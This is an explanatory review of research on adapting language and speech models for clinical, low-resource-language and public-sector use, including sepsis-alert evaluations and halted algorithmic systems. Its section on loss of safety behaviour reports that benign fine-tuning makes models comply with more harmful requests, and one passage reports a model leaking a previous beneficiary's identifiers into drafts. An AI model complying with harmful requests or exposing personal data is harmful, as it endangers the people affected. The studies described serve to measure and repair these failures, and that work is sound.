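*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 clinical studies of these methods. Fine-tuning worked best on narrow tasks with labelled examples, and supplying the model with documents worked best on questions that a guideline answers. In one study, giving GPT-4o a European guideline on heart attacks and related emergencies raised its accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1%. In another, at a German emergency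 department, retrieval introduced formal errors into 23% of responses, and doctors found the model more useful without it. Models built for step-by-step reasoning sometimes gained little or nothing. The reviewers rated 25 of the 35 studies at high risk of bias, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

Models can also leak personal details from the documents they are given. *RAGAL* (2026) describes an assistant that helps a government agency's technical staff by retrieving similar past cases. The model sometimes copied a previous beneficiary's identifiers into a new draft. After the developers masked personal details in the stored cases, it wrote templates with blanks instead, and the system passed 23 of 27 checks, up from 20. The drafts clearly changed, but the gain of three checks could be chance, since the small model's answers vary from run to run.

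### Speech recognition in small languages

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) cites results for Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, in seven languages with little training data. Whisper's error rates ranged from 48% to over 90% before fine-tuning and from 12% to 45% afterwards.

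In *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026) adapted a small version of Whisper to three languages of Vanuatu. Bislama is a creole based largely on English, while Nafsan and Lelepa are Indigenous languages unrelated to it. The table gives word error rates on recordings the researchers kept out of training.

| Language | Training audio | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
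|---|---|---|---|
| Bislama | 30 minutes | 42.0% | 45.9% |
| Bislama | 10 hours | 19.6% | 22.6% |
| Nafsan | 30 minutes | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| Nafsan | 10 hours | 47.8% | 50.8% |
| Lelepa | 30 minutes | 79.2% | 96.5% |
| Lelepa | 2 hours | 84.1% | 75.7% |

Fine-tuning Whisper on half an hour of Bislama, an English-based creole, gave a lower error rate than fine-tuning it on ten hours of Nafsan, probably because Whisper had already been trained on English. Full fine-tuning beat the adapter except on two hours of Lelepa, where full fine-tuning did worse than it had with half an hour. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is less of a problem for an adapter because it has fewer weights to adjust. They don't report error rates from before fine-tuning, so readers can use the table to compare methods and amounts of data but not to measure the total gain.

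*Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026) reports a much better result from equally little data, with a word error rate of 37.5% for an Amazonian language after training on 32 minutes of speech. But the recordings averaged 1.4 seconds, so they were mostly single words and short phrases. With further training, the error rate rose to 40.0%, although the training loss kept falling.

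Training data from a different setting can help, though not always enough. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR)*, Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026) wanted software that could understand Ghanaian teenagers' questions about sexual health. The largest transcribed source in the three target languages was the Bible, so they fine-tuned a small recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, on about 90,000 Bible recordings and tested it on health recordings from local people.

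| Language | Word error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Twi | 106.6% | 95.1% |
| Dagbani | 99.1% | 88.1% |
| Ewe | 109.3% | 64.8% |

Even after the large improvement in Ewe, there were about two errors for every three words, and the Twi version is of no practical use. On an earlier sample of 50 health recordings per language, older single-language recognisers had error rates of 62% in Twi, 56% in Dagbani and 64% in Ewe. Moore and colleagues conclude that checked recordings on the right subject are in short supply, not capable models or computing power. However, the older recognisers also drew on Bible recordings, so the choice of model evidently mattered. Computing power also mattered, because the researchers had to give up their first choice of model, which was too large for their hardware.

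Their project also tested a health app with 50 people, who approved all 26 of its answers to health questions. The app used a different set of models, so this result is not evidence that the fine-tuning worked. In a blind test that did use the fine-tuned recogniser, native speakers read transcripts and guessed the speaker's emotion from 24 options. They were right 16 times in 120 with the fine-tuned model and 8 times with the original, while random guessing would average 5.

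Fine-tuning adds less when a model already performs fairly well. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning lowered the error rate by 3.0 percentage points and an adapter by 2.3, leaving both at around 25.6%. The quality of the transcripts mattered more than their number. Training on dialect films with clean subtitles lowered the error rate by 2.3 points, while training on series from the same platform with unreliable subtitles raised it by 2.9. The study also argues that better published results for Swiss German came largely from models learning the test transcribers' writing conventions rather than from understanding the dialect. A community that relies on such a test could choose the wrong model.

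### Clinical notes from Pakistan

*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 notes from a hospital network that covers 70 Pakistani cities. Clinicians marked every medical problem, test and treatment in the notes. The researchers fine-tuned four medical language models on 120 notes, used 20 to check the training, and tested the models on the other 60. They also fine-tuned the same models on American notes. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of items marked by the model that are correct with the share of real items it found. A perfect score is 1.

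| Model | US training, US test | US training, Pakistani test | Pakistani training, Pakistani test | Pakistani training, US test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Training on local notes raised the score on Pakistani patients by 0.12 to 0.20, and 120 notes were enough. The versions trained on these notes had never trained on the American task, so their low scores in the last column are not due to forgetting. The scores do show that a version made for Pakistan would need further work before use in an American hospital. All the Pakistani notes came from one network, so scores might also be lower at another hospital in Pakistan.

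GPT-3.5, a general model that newer ones have long since overtaken, scored 0.91 on the Pakistani notes without fine-tuning. This is doubtful evidence that local fine-tuning is unnecessary, because GPT-3.5's scores may not be comparable with the others. In all four tests of this kind, its recall (the share of real items found) is identical to its accuracy (the share of words labelled correctly), a pattern the other models' scores don't show. This suggests that the researchers averaged GPT-3.5's scores over all words, including those that belong to no medical item. On accuracy, the locally tuned models scored 93% to 95% and GPT-3.5 scored 91%.

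Hospitals can also fine-tune models without sending records to an outside company. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* describes a German radiotherapy clinic that trained a model on 14,479 of its own letters, inside its own network. The model learned the clinic's usual phrases, the structure of its letters and the doctors' titles. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* reports a Swiss test in which a fine-tuned model wrote better discharge notes than larger models without fine-tuning. But the physicians who rated the notes often disagreed with one another, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

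### Loss of earlier skills

The Vanuatu study also measured catastrophic forgetting. After full fine-tuning on Lelepa, its Whisper model got 26.2% of English words wrong, up from 15.7%, and 40.3% of French words, up from 24.3%. English and French are both official languages of Vanuatu, so these extra errors would also affect the people who benefit from Lelepa recognition.

Xiao and colleagues trained only parts of the model to find the source of the damage. The encoder turns sound into an internal representation, and the decoder turns that into text.

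| What the researchers trained | Lelepa, wrong characters | English, wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not given | 15.7% |
| All weights | 27.3% | 26.2% |
| Adapters in both parts | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| Adapters in the decoder only | 34.7% | 18.3% |
| Adapters in the encoder only | 29.9% | 31.3% |

Every version that learned Lelepa got worse at English. Adapters in both parts look like the best compromise, with nearly the full gain in Lelepa and about half the loss in English. Elsewhere the paper gives the English figure for these adapters as 18.9%, which would make the loss even smaller.

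Adapters did badly when one model learned two new languages in turn. After training on Nafsan, the adapted model's word error rate in Nafsan was 53%. Further training on Lelepa raised the Nafsan error rate to 84%, and two more elaborate kinds of adapter did no better. Full fine-tuning kept the Nafsan error rate at 46%, but the model hardly learned Lelepa, where its error rate was 84%.

Keeping a separate adapter for each language avoids this problem, because the original weights never change. *Efficient Multilingual ASR Finetuning via LoRA Language Experts* (2025) takes this approach, loading the adapter for whichever language is needed. With the adapter off, the model handles English exactly as well as before. But the right adapter has to be chosen in advance, which is hard when people switch languages within a sentence.

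The evidence on adapters is mixed. *Adapting Whisper for Parameter-efficient Code-Switching Speech Recognition via Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) trained models on speech that mixes languages and found that adapters kept performance on single languages close to the original, while full fine-tuning damaged it. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) describes the benefit of adapters as contested. The Vanuatu results suggest that findings differ partly because a language unlike anything in the original training forces larger changes.

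Developers can also blend the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. In *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector* (2025), fine-tuning a speech model to translate rare words made its Chinese transcription collapse entirely. How much blending repaired the damage depended on the formula, and in one case transcription was better than the original model's.

### Loss of safety behaviour

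Fine-tuning can weaken a language model's training to refuse harmful requests, even when every new example is harmless. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary text in several languages, then measured how often they complied with harmful requests from a standard test. For one very small model, the compliance rate often doubled, in English as well as in the new language. After a single pass through Portuguese data with an adapter, a larger model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Results varied widely by model and language, and fine-tuning on Irish had little effect on the small model.

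Part of the increase may come from a model getting better at the language, since a model that barely understands Portuguese can't do much harm in it. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) makes the same point about Hausa, where the usual refusal rate could not distinguish a safe model from one too weak in the language to comply. A useful test therefore has speakers of the language read the answers and also measures how well the model handles ordinary requests.

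Filters for harmful content don't solve the problem, because the new data contain nothing for them to catch. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations, among them that refusals depend on a small share of a model's weights, which ordinary training can disturb. It proposes scoring training examples for risk before use. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss as another case of forgetting and compare ways to prevent it. The one that worked best stores some harmful requests along with the original model's responses to them, and mixes these into the new training:

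loss = error on the new examples + λ × (difference from the original model's outputs on the stored requests)²

The constant λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Across three tasks and three families of models, all the methods led to fewer harmful answers than ordinary fine-tuning, and this method did so without making the model worse at the new task. The tasks were school mathematics, judging the tone of reviews, and programming, so the result may not carry over to a new language. Blending weights also helps, but *BYOL* (2026), which adapts language models to languages with little data, warns that blending is unlikely to guarantee safety in those languages.

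Testing a model only in English is not enough to check whether a repair worked. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a model called Olmo failed on none of one benchmark's harmful requests in English but on 13.7% of them after translation. Another model, Llama, was weakest in English. When the researchers put local names into the requests, the models failed about as often as with generic ones, but only 40% to 45% of the failures were common to both sets. The researchers also paired each harmful request with a similar-looking harmless one, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. An operator can run the same tests before and after fine-tuning and compare the results. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that many Africans routinely mix languages in a sentence, so tests in one language at a time don't reflect how they write.

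### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recogniser from recordings that its community controls. It had reason not to wait for a large company to build one. For Māori Language Week in 2017, Google, Vodafone and the Māori Language Commission asked the public to submit mispronounced place names for a planned app that would teach the correct pronunciations. According to Waatea News (2022), the campaign gathered more than 67,000 names before Google told its partners that its voice software could not recognise te reo Māori, the Māori language.

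The broadcaster's archive holds more than 30 years of radio recordings, including about 1,000 hours of speech. The Spinoff's *reclaiming the future maori voices leading in the age of ai* reports that the broadcaster's models use only material that people contributed with full consent, and that contributors still own their recordings. A licence named after kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the licence covers all partnerships with outside organisations. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a journal article about the broadcaster, attributes this caution to a history of outsiders using Indigenous knowledge without consent or payment.

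Claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown, partly funded the research. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), by Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku, traces this history. In 1986 the tribunal that hears such claims agreed that the Māori language was a treasure, and a later claim over 4G radio frequencies funded the speech recognition work. Te Hiku has since made a synthetic Māori voice and Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation. It also leads Papa Reo, a seven-year government-funded project. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, the project is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools while keeping control of their data.

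Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that the recogniser transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy. The post comes from the chip maker Nvidia, which has an interest in the result because Te Hiku used its software. Scoop (2024) applies the same 92% to Te Hiku's transcription, pronunciation feedback and synthetic speech together, though one figure can hardly measure all three. If the figure means that 8% of words are wrong, it is far better than any result in the Ghana or Vanuatu studies, but an average does not show how well the software handles children, learners or speakers from other regions.

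A community with a smaller archive can still build some tools. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a separate project that made a synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings. The researchers supplied pronunciation rules so the model didn't have to learn everything from the recordings. The voice runs offline on an ordinary machine.

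### When the supplier withdraws the base model

An adapter is a correction to one particular matrix W. If the supplier replaces W, the adapter remains, but the matrix it was meant to correct is gone. *ReLoRA* (2026) attached an adapter trained on one version of Llama to several updated versions, and every combination did worse than the adapter with its original model. Sometimes the adapter doesn't fit the new model at all. In one upgrade that *Heirloom* examines, the new model had fewer layers, most of them of a different kind, and divided text into different units.

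Retraining the adapter on the new model is reliable if the operator still has the local examples. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) points out that the data are often gone by then, and proposes converting the old adapter mathematically. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* instead trains adapters from the start to keep working after an update. Either method could save work, but a hospital would have to test a converted adapter as if it were new, including its safety behaviour.

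Customers may lose a fine-tuned model that runs on the supplier's computers. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with their base model. It plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months after giving notice. From 6 January, existing customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform, and most others lost that option earlier in 2026. The shutdown date depends on the host, since Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027.

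OpenAI's reason, which the software company Tessl quotes, is that newer models follow instructions and formats much better without fine-tuning. That may be true for a business that wants answers in a certain layout, but it is a weaker argument for an agency that fine-tuned a model to follow the local dialect. Only a test on local examples would show whether the newer model can follow that dialect.

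Such an agency has to stop using the model when somebody else schedules the shutdown, even if the model still works well. An organisation that holds its own copy of a model's weights can keep running it, but has to maintain it and forgo later improvements. In either case, the recordings, corrected transcripts and local test questions can be reused for the next model, provided that the people who supplied them agreed to this.

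## Systems in use and the people who monitor them

Two systems have been in use long enough to provide some evidence of what staff do with a deployed model, which replays and fine-tuning experiments leave out. The Epic sepsis model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores reports to a child-welfare hotline.

### The first Epic sepsis model

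Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model, a regression with fixed weights, scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the score at which staff received an alert.

In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the test covered roughly 38,500 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's c-statistic was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model identified 33% of the sepsis cases, finding about 840 and missing about 1,700. Of its alerts, 12% were correct and about 6,100 were false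 alarms.

By the net benefit rule, an alert that is right 12% of the time is better than no alert if staff would want to examine a group of patients with a 12% risk. For sepsis they might, because delayed treatment is dangerous. The cases the alert misses are harder to justify than its false alarms.

Part of the gap between the two c-statistics came from how each side counted sepsis. Epic used billing codes. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone are too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

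The model also took antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because the doctor had noticed the problem first. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that counted only the scores from before treatment began. In that study, the c-statistic fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

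Results also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals that examined why. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* covers the sepsis model and four other Epic models, including those for readmission and missed appointments, and finds lower and more variable c-statistics in outside tests than Epic reports.

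### The suspension at Michigan in April 2020

Michigan switched off the alerts more than a year before the test came out. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision because the pandemic's change in patients had caused false alerts. One of the letter's authors chaired that committee. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) adds that the hospital acted after nurses reported too many alerts, and that this was three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient.

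Their study counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan:

| | Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If only the absence of healthier patients had changed, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been a rate of 14%. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day.

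Wong and colleagues did not measure whether those alerts were accurate. Some may have identified patients who were getting worse, and the paper notes that even accurate alerts disrupt work when staff are short. The nurses' reports and the alert counts are good evidence that the workload had become a problem, but they don't show how much the model's accuracy had changed.

The records in the 2021 test end in October 2019, so the c-statistic of 0.63 reflects the model's performance before the pandemic. The alert was already weak in ordinary conditions, and the hospital stopped it when the number of alerts jumped. According to the letter, the committee decommissioned the model, but the hospital later resumed using the first version for live alerts, then moved to the second in November 2024.

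### The version trained on each hospital's data

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a regression, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. It also adopts Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* describes the local training as a response to criticism. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had started work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan test appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

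Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 health-care organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the second version and more than 100 organisations still using the first.

Three studies from 2026 tested the second version in six health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered four systems where staff saw the alerts. In the other two systems, both in Massachusetts, the model ran without showing staff its alerts. Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham, and the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Tufts Medicine. The last column of the table uses a threshold at which the model finds about 60% of cases.

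| Health system | Trained locally | Patients with sepsis | c-statistic | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Yes | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Yes | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | Yes | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | Yes | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | Yes | 2.9% | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | No | 3.3% | 0.86 | 14.5% |

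The second version of the sepsis model outperformed the first on the c-statistic at all four sites that Wong and colleagues studied. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from local training, because all four sites had trained the second version locally, and its inputs, method and definition of sepsis had also changed.

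Only the Tufts result comes from a model without local training, and its c-statistic of 0.86 falls within the range of the others. Sepsis was about as common at Emory and Mass General Brigham as at Tufts, but 25% and 20% of their flagged patients had it, compared with 14.5% at Tufts. This suggests that local training helps, but the hospitals differ in other ways and the studies scored the model differently. Testing the model with and without local training on the same patients would show whether it does.

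The sites also needed different thresholds. Finding 60% of sepsis cases took a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model found about 42% of the total there, though an alert could hardly have helped someone who was already septic within an hour of arriving.

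### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

The c-statistic depends heavily on which patients a study includes. At Mass General Brigham it was 0.89 overall, but in two-thirds of the visits the emergency department sent the patient home, and a model can easily rank most of these patients below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75. Having many such easily ranked patients may also explain part of MetroHealth's 0.92, since half of the visits there lasted about five hours or less.

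The definition of sepsis also matters. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same 198,494 visits, using a lower threshold than in the table above.

| Definition | Cases | c-statistic | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Medicare's quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model had its highest c-statistic on Medicare's definition of sepsis, but its alerts were right most often on Sepsis-3, which counts more patients as cases. For Sepsis-3, the c-statistic fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues dropped every score after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use to check for sepsis. They still write that performance held up when they counted only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis.

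Most studies count patients rather than the alerts that nurses and doctors respond to. If a patient sets off ten alerts over three days and then develops sepsis, these studies record one success. Tuttle and colleagues instead evaluated the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. With this method, the c-statistic fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for each correct one. Part of the fall in the c-statistic comes from comparing patients only with others at the same point in their stay, which is a harder test.

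Silencing repeat alerts reduces the burden on staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend it. At Tufts, however, a simulated eight-hour silence lowered the hourly c-statistic to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the silence that follows blocks the alert that would have come in time. A hospital that adds silencing should therefore test the alerts as staff will receive them, not just the scores.

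### Effects on patients and the need for a comparison group

None of these tests shows whether patients did better because of the alerts. Even the accuracy figures are uncertain where the alerts were live. The four-site study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help the patient meet the definition, and the alert would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis was no more common than before the switch. But the sites had used the old alerts until then, so the check would miss any effect that both versions share. The researchers would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

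A before-and-after study of the first version reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after alerts began. Dutta and colleagues warn that the study identified patients by billing codes, and that a campaign against sepsis leads staff to record milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 severe cases and 20 deaths. If staff then also record 50 mild cases, with no deaths among them, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% and the odds of death fall by 38%, although the number of deaths is still 20.

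A randomised trial avoids this problem because both groups are treated in the same period and their data are recorded in the same way. MetroHealth ran one in its emergency department, using alerts from the first version of Epic's model. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that, with the alerts, patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, without more harm from excess antibiotics or fluids. The article is an interview with an Epic employee, though it describes the study as independent.

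The trial came out within months of the Michigan test. The two results are compatible, since the Michigan test measured how well the scores predicted sepsis and the trial measured what happened when staff received them. The MetroHealth alerts also went to pharmacists, who could speed up the antibiotics. A hospital might have switched off an alert that was helping its patients if it had read only the Michigan test, or trusted an alert that missed most of its sepsis cases if it had read only the trial. A hospital could find out whether the alerts help its own patients by randomly withholding them from some.

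### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County built its tool from its own records and has since rebuilt it. The second version followed an independent evaluation of the first. The Associated Press reports that the inputs include data on births, Medicaid, drug treatment, mental health, jail and probation. The score predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years of an investigation. Public authorities make that decision, so an accurate score may partly predict how they behave, not only how much danger a child is in.

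The county must investigate the most serious kind of report whatever the score is (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). For other reports, which concern a risk of harm, screeners see the score and use their own judgement.

This discretion makes it hard to tell how the tool affects racial disparities. Rittenhouse's study found smaller gaps between Black and White children when screeners had the score. A study of the score's recommendations alone could reach the opposite conclusion with data from the same county. The invented figures below show how.

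| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners without a score | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| The score alone, with a fixed cut-off | 56% | 40% | 16 points |
| Screeners who see the score | 46% | 41% | 5 points |

These numbers show that the score is more unequal than the screeners' decisions, that screeners correct it, and that the gap halved after the tool arrived. A critic could cite the first two findings and a defender the third. To predict the effect of a halt, the county would compare the first and third rows. The second row matters if the county plans to give screeners less freedom to overrule the score.

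The first row is the hardest to fill in. The county can see what screeners did before August 2016, but policies, staff and families have changed since then. The second evaluation, led by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University, examined the tool together with the policies that accompanied it. If the county switched off the score but kept the policies, part of any effect might remain.

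The fallback could also be a risk form that staff fill in by hand, instead of unaided judgement. About two-thirds of US states use a version of one such form, Structured Decision Making, according to the county's 2024 paper on predictive risk algorithms. A fair test of the Allegheny tool for those states would compare it with that form.

The tool is still in use. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense in a copy from August 2026 and says that the county has advised other places on similar tools. The page also mentions community engagement before the launch. Residents who commented then were judging a proposal, so their views are a poor guide to whether families who have since been investigated would want the county to adjust the tool or stop using it.

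### Tools that US health systems retired in 2025

Hospital executives gave very different reasons for dropping AI tools in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*:

- FMOL Health in Louisiana ended its contract for a billing tool before launch, because installing it was far more complex than the seller had said.
- Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual guide that told patients where to seek care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when something else would have suited them better.
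- City of Hope in California stopped using commercial software for improving clinical records because of concerns about security and privacy, and built its own.
- Mahaska Health, a one-hospital system in Iowa, gave up separate pilot projects that were unproven in daily work or likely to duplicate Epic's planned features.

Of the four accounts, only Baptist Health's involves wrong advice to patients, and none mentions a change in the population. The best indication of what patients thought is the low use of Baptist Health's guide. It suggests that few wanted that guide, but doesn't show whether they would have preferred a better one or none.

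Other health systems adjusted their AI tools. John Muir Health in California kept pilots with poor uptake and disappointing results because the sellers kept improving them in response to its feedback. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio relaunched a service-desk chatbot after its opt-out had failed. These are executives' accounts from a handful of health systems, so they illustrate possible reasons for a halt but can't show how common each reason is.

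### Who checks a model after launch

Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues, write that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) write in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that maintenance after launch has long depended on complaints from users. They want hospitals to keep complaints as a last resort and add three methods: building models that are less sensitive to change, watching for planned changes in software or treatment, and automatically monitoring accuracy and inputs.

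Complaints did reveal the problem at Michigan in April 2020, when nurses noticed the extra alerts within weeks. But staff don't see the alerts a model fails to send. Before the pandemic, the same model was missing two-thirds of sepsis cases, and measuring that took a study of stored records. A hospital that relies on complaints will therefore tend to hear about models that alert too often, and may keep one that misses most of the patients it is supposed to find.

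Automatic monitoring can detect missed cases once outcomes are known, but it can also flag changes too small to matter to patients. Watching for planned changes requires experts who know which models each change will affect. Davis and colleagues call for advice suited to local resources, so that patients benefit at small community hospitals as well as at large academic centres.

Most of the evidence on the second version of Epic's sepsis model comes from large health systems with their own researchers. Mass General Brigham also includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. The model's c-statistic there was 0.89, about the same as at the academic centres, but the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.12 instead of 0.25, as expected where sepsis is rarer. Either hospital alone would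 have had too few cases to check the model's accuracy for particular groups of patients.

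## How systems came to be halted, and what followed

The University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alerts about a month after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. Public agencies have often taken much longer. Robodebt, an Australian system that matched records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits, ran for nearly four years, although reviews, news reports and legal challenges had shown the harm it was doing. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), which includes Robodebt, is the earliest of three collections of systems that organisations dropped or that critics wanted dropped.

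### Three collections of cases

Redden and colleagues looked for government systems that help or replace human decision-making and had been paused or cancelled by an agency. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020, covering Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. They found 61 systems and studied 12 in depth, with 23 interviews. Agencies had halted 31 of the 61 after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition, though some of the police forces concerned may already have tried it.

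In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against particular systems. They took cases from incident databases, research articles and conversations with experts, kept those with enough public documentation, and stopped adding cases when new ones raised no new themes. In 24 of the 40 cases, an organisation had abandoned the system. The researchers did not draw the cases at random, so this 60% is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer dropped it, even if dozens of others kept it.

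*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) drew its cases from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Of the repository's 2,109 entries, 143 described the organisation's response with a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped". The researchers removed 52 of these, for example because the organisation had only updated the system or later brought it back. That left 91 cases from 2016 to 2025, and in 77 of them the system was already in use.

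| | Redden and colleagues | Johnson and colleagues | Chappidi and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 61 public systems | 40 campaigns | 91 incidents |
| Outcome | All paused, cancelled or banned | 24 abandoned, 16 still in use | All abandoned |
| Halted after use began | 31 | Most of those abandoned | 77 |
| Must harm be the reason? | No | Yes, actual or possible harm | No |
| Most common factor | Doubts about effectiveness (31) | Harm, by definition | Ethical concerns (81) |

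Adding the totals would count some systems more than once. Johnson and colleagues also searched the AIAAIC repository, and both their collection and that of Redden and colleagues include PredPol, a program for planning police patrols.

### Why the reasons differ between collections

Doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions that Redden and colleagues recorded. (This is a separate count from the 31 systems that agencies halted after use began.) Criticism or protest from outside government contributed to 26 decisions, critical news reports to 24 and legal action to 19. An agency's own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias contributed to only 13. Most decisions had several causes, with an average of 2.4 per system.

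Chappidi and Singh found ethical concerns in 81 of their 91 cases, including bias in 41 and privacy or security in 41. Poor model performance was a factor in 23. Taken at face value, the two collections suggest that agencies mostly halt systems that don't work, while organisations in general mostly halt systems that are unjust.

Much of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the causes. Redden and colleagues' list mixes reasons with the people who raised them. If residents protested that a system was biased, the case would count as outside criticism, and it would count as a government concern about bias only if the agency agreed. Chappidi and Singh instead recorded what the concern was about, whoever raised it.

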